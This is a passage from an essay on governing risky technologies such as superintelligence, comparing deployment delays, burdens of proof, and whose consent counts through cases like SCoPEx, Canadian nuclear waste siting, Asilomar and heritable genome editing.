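Waiting is better if 1,000*p* is greater than 10, so the break-even probability is 1%. Someone who compared deploying now only with never deploying would accept any risk up to 9.2%. If the risk is between 1% and 9.2%, deploying now is better than never deploying, but waiting is better than both.

The break-even point rises if people learn less during the delay, or if they refuse to act on what they have learned:

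| What happens after the delay | Waiting is better than deploying now if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| People learn the truth and deploy a safe system | 1% |
| Tests catch only one catastrophic system in five | 5% |
| Tests are perfect, but the group rejects 58% of safe systems | 5.9% |
| The group never approves any system | 9.2% |

The 58% comes from the earlier example of five people deciding by unanimity. A veto that makes agreement unlikely can therefore remove much of the value of waiting. The last row shows a permanent ban, under which learning has no value because nobody will use the knowledge.

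The example makes the delay look rather painless because it counts only 10 units of loss. Some of that loss may be lives, and the death of a patient during the delay is irreversible too. Extinction is worse because it kills everyone, including those who could have corrected the mistake. This is a good reason to treat irreversible deployments differently, but only if people learn something from the delay.

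### Who has to prove what

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, would let innovators proceed by default rather than wait for agreement. R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* describes his "permissionless innovation" as the idea that society thrives when innovators don't need prior approval. Thierer contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls "mother, may I". In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he presents the two as opposite ends of a policy range, with hybrids in between.

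Permissionless innovation lets a company go ahead until someone shows that its product does harm, at which point courts or regulators step in. An article in Communications of the ACM defends this approach for AI. The precautionary principle lets the government set limits before any harm occurs if it thinks the risks are too great. The strict form of the principle requires the company to show first that its product is safe. The choice between the two rules matters most when the evidence is poor, because whoever has to provide proof will then usually lose.

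Shapira hosted a debate on this point, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants an "FDA for AI", like the American agency that approves medicines. A company would have to persuade independent experts that its system met a safety standard. A company that failed could improve its system and apply again. He pointed to nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years.

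Ball replied that aviation regulators ask for specific facts about an aircraft's parts rather than proof that it won't crash, and he doubted that anyone could list such facts for a system that does almost everything. He also feared that industries threatened by AI would use the regulator to block it, for example by insisting that a model cause no job losses. Ball would rely more on companies' liability for the damage they do. When Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?", Ball conceded that liability doesn't help in that case.

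ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) prefers incident monitoring and audits to a ban, but monitoring works well only for mistakes that people survive. Winter and Bullock observe in *Radical Optionality* that precaution gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers for irreversible steps and on critics for ordinary products, though the two sides would still disagree about which systems belong in which group.

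Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but the true number was about 17. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept refusing to approve it until the company supplied better evidence. The low American number therefore supports his case for prior approval better than the figure he gave. But Kelsey's delay worked partly because doctors in other countries were prescribing the drug, and over 10,000 babies were harmed before those doctors understood the cause. Under a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, no country would discover the harms by using it first, so that knowledge would have to come from research.

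### A condition or a permanent ban

A prohibition can last forever even if it has a condition for ending it, because the condition may be impossible to meet. thezvi reports that one of the Statement's defenders said developers can prove a technology safe before they build it. thezvi, who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone can prove this of a superintelligence and would settle for an acceptably low risk, since not building it also has large downsides. Requiring scientists to agree that the risk is below a stated figure would give developers a target, while requiring certainty would make the prohibition permanent.

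People may also keep postponing a decision they could make. Bostrom describes a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait one more minute. A society could do the same even if everyone in it were consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will always prefer to wait, and by the time they are old, others with the same preference will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but he worries about an international body with wide discretion over timing.

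Supporters of a prohibition differ on how long it should last. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Scher and colleagues expect their proposed halt to last "potentially decades". Their draft sets no fixed end date, but the parties could change the limits on training, and few countries would need to agree to a change. The halt would therefore be easier to end than one under a treaty that every member must agree to amend.

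Critics expect any halt to do damage beyond the delay itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a moratorium by one country would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies" and help China. Bostrom adds that chips and algorithms might improve during a pause, so that AI would advance more suddenly when the pause ended. Ball thinks the only group licensed to do research during a ban would gain a dangerous monopoly. Each of these harms grows with the length of the halt.

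A deadline helps only if the law also specifies what happens when the deadline passes without a decision. Under American drug law, a company can begin a clinical trial 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, but it can't sell a new medicine until the agency approves it. AI law could similarly let contained research proceed after a short deadline unless the regulator objects, but require explicit approval before a developer publishes a model's weights.

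A ban could also have a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless people renew it. Opponents of AI would then have to win a vote every few years, and a deadlock would favour developers. That may be reasonable if a system's owner can withdraw it, but it is risky if nobody can. A review clause is weaker, because it requires people to reconsider the evidence but leaves the ban in place if they can't agree. A review clause would work better if the law also funded the safety research and stated in advance which results would justify lifting the ban.

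A deadline can also conflict with a limit on risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) modelled a developer that promises to keep the chance of losing control of AI below about 1% a month and to deliver every advance no more than 12 months late. At full speed, the most dangerous stage of development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The permitted delay extends this stage to 30 months. Even if the developer spent all its computing power on safety research, it would need at least 17.2 of those months to make the final system safe enough.

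The developer can't keep its promises of both a safe system and a date if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes. If research is about a fifth more productive than that minimum, the developer can keep both by doing safety research first and building the stronger systems afterwards. The total risk then falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so legislators who make both promises should decide beforehand which one to give up if they can't keep both.

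## Who must be asked

A law that makes agreement a precondition also has to specify whose agreement counts. Suppose an American company wants to publish the weights of a powerful new model. People defend at least four answers, and the company would have to ask a different group of people under each.

A developer might need to ask only the few other developers who could release a similar model and the governments that could stop them. If they all agreed to wait, nobody would release the model, so this is the group that matters for the unilateralist's curse. But most of the people who would suffer from the group's mistakes are outside it.

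Under the all-subjected principle, everyone who has to obey a decision should have a say in it. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) cites Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. If Congress had to license the model, this principle would give Americans a say, because they must obey Congress's laws. Without a licensing requirement, the company would have nobody to ask, because nobody has to obey its decision to publish a model.

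The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, whether or not they have to obey it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Under this principle, a company deploying a model would have to ask, for example, a translator in Kenya who might lose work and a hospital in Brazil that criminals might attack with the model's help.

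Some people also have a specific right that the project would affect, such as ownership of land or of a copyright in the training data. This group is usually smaller, and its members can often refuse only for themselves. For example, a farmer who keeps a company off their own field can't stop it from building on the next one.

### Voting on who can vote

People can't simply vote to choose between these lists, because they would first have to decide who can vote, and before that, who gets to decide that. The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this the problem of constituting the demos, the group entitled to decide. It is also called the boundary problem.

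*The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson, 2021) argues that the regress is less serious than it looks. Suppose a departing monarch gives everyone an equal right to speak and vote, and the people then debate a proposal and pass it unanimously. Their decision is democratic even though they never voted on the monarch's rules. This is a good reply, but it shows only that a group can begin without a vote, and people still need some other reason to prefer one group to another.

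Goodin found a difficulty in the all-affected principle, which looks like such a reason. Some illustrators may lose their income if the company publishes its model, and some patients may miss a treatment if it doesn't. Nobody can know which group the decision will affect until it is made, so both need a say beforehand. Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any of the options could possibly affect. Since the company could use the same money and computing power for almost anything else, this means nearly everybody. In principle, Goodin would allow "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything", wherever they live.

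Goodin admits that this is impractical but sees no harm in including too many people. If a decision affects a thousand people and a million others also vote, the million have no reason to prefer either side, so their votes should cancel out. Lagerspetz objects that people with nothing at stake may vote out of prejudice, or because they disapprove of how others live. Even if the million tossed coins, a thousand people who all wanted the same result would lose about 16% of the time. If 51% of the million voted against them, they would almost certainly lose.

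The philosopher Laura Valentini doubts that any single principle can settle who should decide. In *Who Should Decide?* (2024), she borrows Robert Nozick's example of a person who turns down several offers of marriage. The rejected suitors may be deeply affected, but they have no right to a vote on the decision. Valentini also compares two votes in 2016, when she was an Italian living in Britain and could vote in neither. She expected the American presidential election to affect her more than the Brexit referendum, but felt more wronged by her exclusion from the referendum. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, and it was changing the terms on which they had moved there.

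People can have a say in a decision without having a vote on it. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak at a meeting, union membership, and rules that make officials consider the effects on outsiders. They also discuss giving people influence in proportion to how strongly a decision affects them. These forms of influence make the principle more workable, but they are much weaker than a precondition, because a company can listen to everyone and go ahead anyway.

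### Future people and foreigners

Lagerspetz argues that future people have no right to participate, because they can't authorise anyone to act for them, though a spokesperson for their interests might still improve decisions. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, describes a stronger proposal by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, under which "guardian angels" would vote on behalf of future people. If there will be 10¹⁶ future people, the estimate Häggström used, their guardians would outvote the living by more than a million to one. Arrhenius found that some versions of the proposal lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best choice is the one that produces the most total well-being. Anyone who rejects that view has a reason to give each future person less than a full vote.

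Foreigners can speak for themselves, but the country making a decision seldom has to listen to them. The political scientist Robert Dahl had a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should be able to vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Dahl found this hard to dismiss. Foreigners' own governments usually speak for them, but this leaves out people whose governments are not in the negotiations, and it is a poor substitute for consent where people can't vote their government out.

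### A balloon over northern Sweden

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, shows how hard it can be to decide who has standing, meaning a recognised claim to be heard. It was meant to study solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. According to the Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory that ran it, a balloon with propellers would rise to about 20 kilometres and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, probably calcium carbonate. It would then fly back through the plume, about a kilometre long, to take measurements. The researchers wanted to know, among other things, whether some particles would damage the ozone layer less than sulphates.

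The Swedish Space Corporation was to launch the balloon in June 2021 from Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, so that the team could test its propellers, winch, power supply and communications without releasing anything. The team had looked for an American launch site, but the pandemic and scheduling problems ruled one out for that summer.

The physical risk was small. Balloons can come down in the wrong place, but this one would have landed in an area with very few people. There were more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights in 2019. Even the later release would have been only a tiny amount of calcium carbonate, an ingredient in toothpaste. If the team had used sulphate instead, it would have released less of it than an airliner releases in one minute.

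The Saami, an Indigenous people whose homeland includes Kiruna, learned about the flight from campaigners. In February 2021 the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee. They warned that spraying the stratosphere could disrupt the weather and food supplies of billions of people and weaken efforts to cut emissions, though they did not claim that the flight itself would hurt anyone. They also objected that nobody had consulted the Saami or the Swedish government, and that Harvard had appointed an almost entirely American committee. Their letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (Saami Council, 2021), ends with a demand that nobody advance the technology "in the absence of full, global consensus on its acceptability".

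That March, the committee recommended suspending the flight until people in Sweden had been able to discuss it. The Swedish Space Corporation dropped the flight, and the committee expected a delay until 2022, according to AFP (2021). The Keutsch Group supported the recommendation and promised to listen to the discussion, which never took place. The researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work, and in March 2024 the lead scientist, Frank Keutsch, gave up the experiment. Shaw and Stock, in *An Update on SCoPEx*, announced the decision for Harvard without giving a reason. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the lack of a flight to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents.

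The Saami Council was in effect making two claims. The first was local: as people who live around Kiruna, the Saami could reasonably expect someone to ask them before using their homeland for a controversial project, however safe the flight was. The second rested on fears about global weather, which gave them no stronger claim than farmers in India or Nigeria, whom nobody had asked either. If those fears were enough to block the flight, anyone on Earth could have blocked it.

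There is a practical reason to object to a harmless test because of where it might lead. *Dimming the midnight sun?*, a 2023 study of the dispute, explains that Indigenous peoples have often found that their only chance to stop a project is early on. Once a developer has spent a lot of money, it tends to use consultation to tell people what it has already decided. The Saami Council also pointed out that the first flight's only purpose was to make the later release possible.

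The opposing argument is that experiments can show a technology to be dangerous as well as useful, and an early veto prevents anyone from finding out. Governments distinguished experiments from deployment in 2010, when they agreed under the Convention on Biological Diversity that geoengineering should wait for an adequate scientific basis but made an exception for small, controlled studies. SCoPEx would have needed the committee's approval again before releasing any particles.

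Blocking a harmless test therefore seems justified mainly when objectors cannot reliably stop the harmful steps that follow. The Saami Council had some reason to doubt that it could, because Harvard had chosen the people who would decide. Likewise, outsiders have more reason to object to a contained experiment on a powerful AI model if the company alone decides whether to deploy the model afterwards than if a regulator must approve the next step.

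Blocking a test also affects how the next researchers behave. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, reports in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that one of the project's leaders said, "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Bedsworth blames the timing, since Harvard created the committee several years into the project. Australian scientists did better by asking early. They tested a way of brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef with the consent of the local Indigenous organisation, which sent an observer.

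### Choosing a place for nuclear waste

Used nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries that produce it plan to bury it deep underground. The people near the site take on most of the local risk, so it is easier to identify whom to ask than it was for SCoPEx. The United States and Canada took opposite approaches.

In 1987 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to stop comparing sites and study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The law let Nevada's governor veto the choice but let Congress override the veto by a simple majority in each house. Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed the site in April 2002, and by July the House had overridden him 306 to 117 and the Senate 60 to 39. Lagerspetz's objection would lead us to expect this result when a large group with little at stake can outvote a small group with a lot at stake.

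Nevada kept fighting the nuclear waste repository planned for Yucca Mountain. One of its senators, Harry Reid, became Senate majority leader in 2007, and the Obama administration moved to abandon the project in 2010. The government had spent about $15 billion, and the mountain still holds no waste. But it was never obvious who spoke for the place that would host the repository. Officials in Nye County, where the mountain is, supported it, while the Western Shoshone, who claim the land under an 1863 treaty, opposed it.

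In 2010, Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, a non-profit funded by the nuclear industry, began looking for communities to host a nuclear waste site. It promised to build only where the rock was suitable and the hosts were "informed and willing", according to the Lake of the Woods District Stewardship Association. Twenty-two communities volunteered. The organisation studied maps and records, then drilled test holes, and by 2020 had ruled out all but two areas. A community could withdraw at any time until it signed a final agreement.

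Both areas are in Ontario. In the south, the municipality of South Bruce held a referendum in October 2024, and 51.2% voted in favour. That site also needed the agreement of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, which had not yet decided. In the north-west, 640 people voted in Ignace, a township of about 1,200. About 77% of them were in favour, and the council then agreed unanimously. Members of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted in November to go forward, and the organisation chose the north-western site that month.

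The payments were large for such small places. Ignace was to receive about $170 million over about 80 years, or about $1,800 a year for each resident, and South Bruce would have received $418 million over 138 years. Buchanan and Tullock would approve, since those who benefit are compensating those who bear the burden. A critic could reply that a poor town with few other employers is not entirely free to refuse.

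The votes were not final approval. NWMO's *Regulatory process* describes Ignace and Wabigoon Lake as agreeing to enter the regulatory phase as "potential host communities". According to the Government of Canada, the First Nation is also running its own assessment and approval process alongside the federal reviews.

The neighbours have been less willing. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Notice of early decision with reasons* (2026) places the site 21 kilometres from Wabigoon Lake and 43 from Ignace, and other communities are affected too. Eagle Lake First Nation, which says the site is in its traditional territory, has challenged the selection in court. Dryden, a nearby city with about six times as many people as Ignace, had no vote on hosting. In October 2026 its council decided to oppose federal plans to speed up the project, according to nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026). People along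 the transport routes also face some risk, and so will people not yet born, since the work alone should take about 160 years.

In March 2026 the Impact Assessment Agency decided that the project needed a further assessment, but in June ministers proposed to list it as a project of national interest. Law (2026), in *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project*, reports that the government published formal notice of the proposal in September and puts the project's cost at $26 billion. We the Nuclear Free North's *Canada* (2026) warns that listing would guarantee approval whatever the evidence on safety. The concern is serious because, once a project is listed, the law treats the findings normally needed for federal permits as already made in its favour, though ministers can attach conditions. The hosts agreed to a full review, so a shorter one would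 change what they agreed to.

Canada's approach has gone better so far than the United States' approach in Nevada, but neither country has a working repository. A search for willing hosts can also fail to find one, and Canada took 14 years just to choose a site.

### Free, prior and informed consent

Wabigoon Lake's position rests partly on a standard called free, prior and informed consent, which applies to decisions about Indigenous peoples' lands and rights. Consent is free if nobody has coerced or manipulated the people giving it, prior if they give it before the decision, and informed if they understand what the project will do. The best-known statement of the standard is in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007.

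The Declaration's wording leaves open whether this is a veto. Article 32 requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent before approving a project that affects their land. Many governments read this as a duty to seek consent, and think they may still go ahead if honest negotiations fail. Many Indigenous organisations reply that consent means nothing if people can't refuse it. Article 29 is stricter. It requires governments to ensure that nobody stores hazardous materials, which include nuclear waste, on Indigenous land without consent.

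James Anaya, a former UN special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, took a middle position. He argued that the greater the effect on a people's lives or lands, the stronger the presumption against going ahead without their consent. This is a sensible reading of both articles. It would give the Saami a strong claim to be consulted about a balloon flight, but probably not a veto, while a people could refuse a repository under its land.

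Canadian courts have mostly rejected a veto. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that regulators should have consulted Kebaowek First Nation with the aim of reaching agreement before approving a different, shallow waste site near Ottawa. She also said the Declaration gave no veto. The Federal Court of Appeal has since reversed her decision and found no expanded duty to consult.

Even if affected peoples are given a full veto, someone must decide which peoples hold it. Link2Build's *Ontario's proposed nuclear waste repository must obtain consent* (2026) argues that every affected First Nation must agree to the repository. There are 28 First Nations in the surrounding treaty area alone. If each had a veto and was independently 95% likely to accept, the chance that all 28 would accept is only 24%.

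### A model with no host

Parts of the Canadian approach would suit AI where it is tied to a place. Data centres have neighbours, some of whom have already tried to block them. Models are also used in particular places. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month, so a country can withdraw from a hosted service much as a Canadian town could withdraw from the search.

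But Italy could not opt out of the risk that a dangerous model poses to everyone. That risk has no host community, so no town or country can accept it on everyone else's behalf, and the developer can't look for a more willing host elsewhere.

Someone has to decide who represents whom. Governments are the obvious choice, but the outcome would depend heavily on how their votes were weighted. If each had one vote, two-thirds of the UN's members could approve a release while representing less than a tenth of the world's population. If votes were proportional to population, India and China could together block anything that needed two-thirds, and people in China would have no way to vote out the government that cast their votes. Assemblies chosen by lot could represent people more directly, but some authority would still have to set them up and decide what to do with their conclusions.

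Smaller groups have the same problem. In Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off British Columbia, one of the two Haida band councils consented to an ocean fertilisation experiment. The other council had not approved it, and many Haida people said the consent did not represent them. A developer that wants permission can usually find somebody willing to give it, which is a good reason not to let the developer choose whom to ask. Harvard appointed the committee that reviewed SCoPEx, and the Saami Council objected to that as well as to the flight. An AI company that picks its own outside advisers invites the same complaint.

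## Scientific consensus and societal consensus

The Statement on Superintelligence requires agreement from scientists and support from the public. Geneticists have set both kinds of condition for their own work. In 1974 they stopped some experiments until they could agree on safety rules, which took seven months. Since 2015 many of them have said that nobody should create genetically edited babies without "broad societal consensus", but no one has worked out how to tell whether such a consensus exists.

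### A pause in gene splicing

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can turn human cells cancerous in the laboratory. Microbiologists feared that the altered bacteria might infect people, and Berg called off the experiment. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had found much easier ways to join DNA, and participants at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, as Peterson (2010) recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*.

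The academy gave the job to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists to put off two types of experiment, those that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and those that used DNA from animal viruses. The pause was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions", a much weaker condition than proof of safety. The letter had no legal force, but Berg later said that everyone had observed the pause. One company included a notice with its enzymes telling customers not to use them for the suspended experiments.

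The scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants, 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers mainly invited people who already did this research or planned to. They invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People. Beckwith couldn't come, and they turned down the younger member he suggested instead. Nobody came from China or the Global South, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*.

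The participants disagreed about how dangerous the work was, and some thought it wasn't dangerous at all. Berg recalled that the debate turned when somebody suggested sorting experiments by risk and matching the precautions to each class. People who couldn't agree on the size of a risk could still agree that riskier experiments needed stricter containment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

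| Containment | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that are unlikely to make an organism more harmful | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Combinations that might cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria |
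| High | Combinations that might cause severe disease or damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |

Some experiments were to wait until better containment existed, including work with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful substances. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed breeding "disarmed" bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would be less dangerous.

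Brenner also pressed the organisers to hold votes, which they had been reluctant to do because they didn't know how the votes would go. The participants approved the recommendations almost unanimously by a show of hands, though some of the best-known scientists there objected strongly. They were agreeing on how to work while the danger was unknown. Experiments and workshops in 1977 and 1978 later provided evidence that the work was safe, and the government then relaxed the rules. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

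The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most American medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines. Its advisory committee's first draft was weaker than what the scientists had agreed on at Asilomar. Berg objected, 48 biologists signed a letter of protest, and the committee tightened the text before the agency issued it in June 1976. The guidelines applied only to the agency's own laboratories and those it funded, so a private company could legally ignore them.

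### The review board in Cambridge

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In June 1976 a Boston weekly ran a cover story headed "BIOHAZARDS AT HARVARD", and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing. On 7 July the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to experiments that needed the two highest federal levels of containment, P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the halt.

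The council also set up a review board of mostly laypeople that included a doctor and a public health nurse. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. It decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed. Vellucci then voted with everyone else for the board's plan, which passed 9 to 0 on 7 February 1977, seven months after the halt began.

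The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories doing P3 work to use weakened bacteria, and it banned anything riskier. The laboratories had to test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and, as far as the technology allowed, check whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' guts. Each institution's safety committee needed at least one outside member approved by the city's health board. The ordinance set a fine of $200 a day for violations and let the city close a laboratory. It also covered private companies.

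The board managed this partly because the council had asked it only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, not whether people should splice genes at all. The council also had the power to act on the answer, and each halt had an end date, so opponents of the research could not win just by prolonging the argument.

### Why agreement came quickly and what it left out

Berg thinks much of the speed of the agreement at Asilomar came from timing. The researchers raised the alarm themselves, before a determined opposition had formed, and everyone at the meeting wanted the science to continue. They also had reason to expect that others would write the rules if they didn't. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, told them that courts could hold them liable for accidents and that the Department of Labor could regulate their laboratories.

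At the time of the Asilomar conference, few companies had invested in biotechnology. Investment grew rapidly and scientists became more secretive after the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities own patents on federally funded research, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025).

The organisers also kept the discussion to safety. Twenty-five years later, one of the few non-scientists who had attended brought many of the original leaders back to Asilomar to ask whether a similar meeting could still succeed. They concluded that the first meeting had succeeded only because of this narrow focus, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

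Critics object to that. Peterson describes several questions they wanted the scientists to discuss, such as whether humans should direct their own evolution and whether other measures could bring the promised benefits. A better diet, for example, can prevent some cases of diabetes that engineered insulin would treat. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. On this view, the meeting protected the public from accidents but excluded it from the decision.

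Berg replies that the larger questions were still far off in 1975 and that a short meeting had to deal with the urgent one. This answer is reasonable for gene therapy but weaker for biological weapons. The organisers excluded weapons from the agenda because a 1972 treaty already banned them. The Soviet Union, which had signed that treaty and sent scientists to Asilomar, was secretly setting up a large programme to make weapons with genetic engineering.

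Berg did not expect the Asilomar approach to settle disputes over embryo research or genetically modified crops, in which people disagree about religion and ethics and stand to gain or lose money. He wrote that compromise on these might be possible only "by political means, where majority rule prevails".

### The condition on edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. In 2015 Chinese researchers reported using CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise editing method, on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the national science academies of the United States, China and Britain held a summit on the subject. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, chaired its committee.

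The committee's statement called any clinical use irresponsible until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Ten years later, the Statement on Superintelligence set nearly the same two conditions.

In February 2017 a committee of the US academies took a different position, saying that clinical trials "should be permitted" to prevent serious disease, under strict oversight and when patients had no reasonable alternative. Françoise Baylis, a philosopher who had helped write the 2015 statement, complained in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017) that the committee had quietly changed the question. She pointed out that the question in 2015 was whether anyone should edit embryos for reproduction at all. The committee took that for granted when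 the aim was to treat disease, and asked the public mainly about enhancement, such as making children stronger or cleverer. Its report also referred only to "the public", without defining it, whereas the 2015 statement had listed the people to include, among them patients, people with disabilities and faith leaders.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists worldwide condemned the experiment, often saying that it went against an international consensus. In *Human Genome Editing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Baylis asked what consensus they meant. The case is a poor test of the societal condition because the experiment also broke the looser rules of 2017. The father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm before fertilisation.

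In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg and Baylis, called for a global moratorium on pregnancies involving heritable genome editing, for a fixed period of perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave notice, consulted other countries and established "broad societal consensus in the nation". Carolyn Riley Chapman, a geneticist and ethicist, disputed that phrase in The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’*. An international commission followed in 2020. Scully (2020), in *Heritable human genome editing*, notes that the commission deliberately concentrated on scientific and technical questions. It left each country to hold its own public discussion before deciding.

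The role of public agreement therefore changed several times in five years:

| Document | What it asks of the public | Which public |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit statement | Consensus before any clinical use | People in many countries |
| 2017 US report | Participation, with no consensus needed to treat serious disease | Not defined |
| 2019 call for a moratorium | Consensus before a country allows a particular use | The people of that country |
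| 2020 commission | Discussion before a country decides | The people of that country |

The move to national consensus makes the condition easier to meet, but people with edited genomes can emigrate and have children elsewhere, so one country's decision would eventually affect others.

None of these documents specifies how anyone would measure consensus or who would declare it. This matters because poll results can depend on which question is asked. In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth. But 65% said it would take medical technology too far if developing the treatment meant testing on human embryos, which it would. Under a two-thirds rule, the first question would show consensus for editing, while the second would fall just short of consensus against it. A government that wanted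 to allow editing could choose the first question, and its opponents could choose the second.

### Whether societal consensus is possible

Baylis accepts much of this criticism and admits that she has no complete answer to how people would recognise a consensus. She still defends the condition, arguing in Impact Ethics' *Human genome editing* (2017) that the human genome belongs to everyone, so scientists and other elites have no right to decide its future alone. In the BMJ, she calls consensus necessary but not sufficient, so a popular project could still be wrong.

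She suggests borrowing from communities that already decide by consensus. Quakers look for a shared sense of direction and don't require every member to agree. She also cites a description of Navajo practice, in which people keep talking until they all agree or the opponents no longer think it worthwhile to argue. This is close to the rough consensus of internet engineers, and here too opponents may give up from exhaustion. A whole country would also find it difficult to copy a method that depends on people knowing each other and expecting to meet again.

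Chapman thinks broad consensus is out of reach. Some people regard an embryo as a person and will never accept an experiment that destroys one. Others fear that gene editing would make society less willing to accommodate people with disabilities, while some families affected by genetic disease want it as soon as possible. Even people who would allow it for "serious disease" disagree about whether a raised risk of cancer in middle age counts. Chapman still wants governments to consult widely, but expects governments, investors, scientists and well-organised groups of fairly wealthy people to control the outcome.

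Baylis replied with two examples of consensus, the ban on reproductive cloning and the rule against growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. She expects any consensus to be fragile, because new events or beliefs can upset it.

Her second example, the 14-day limit on embryo research, supports that last point but also weakens her argument. Expert committees proposed the limit, and Britain's Parliament made it law in 1990 over the objections of people who opposed all embryo research, so agreement largely came after the decision. In 2021, about two years after her reply, the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped the limit from its list of absolute prohibitions. The cloning ban is a better example, but it only shows agreement to forbid something. People can agree to forbid a technology for different reasons, whereas to permit one they also have to agree on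 who may use it and for what.

A reviewer of Baylis's book *Altered Inheritance* found her persuasive on the need to think collectively but thought she gave few details about how to do it. That seems right, since her argument is a good reason to consult far more people than scientists usually do but doesn't give a regulator a test to apply.

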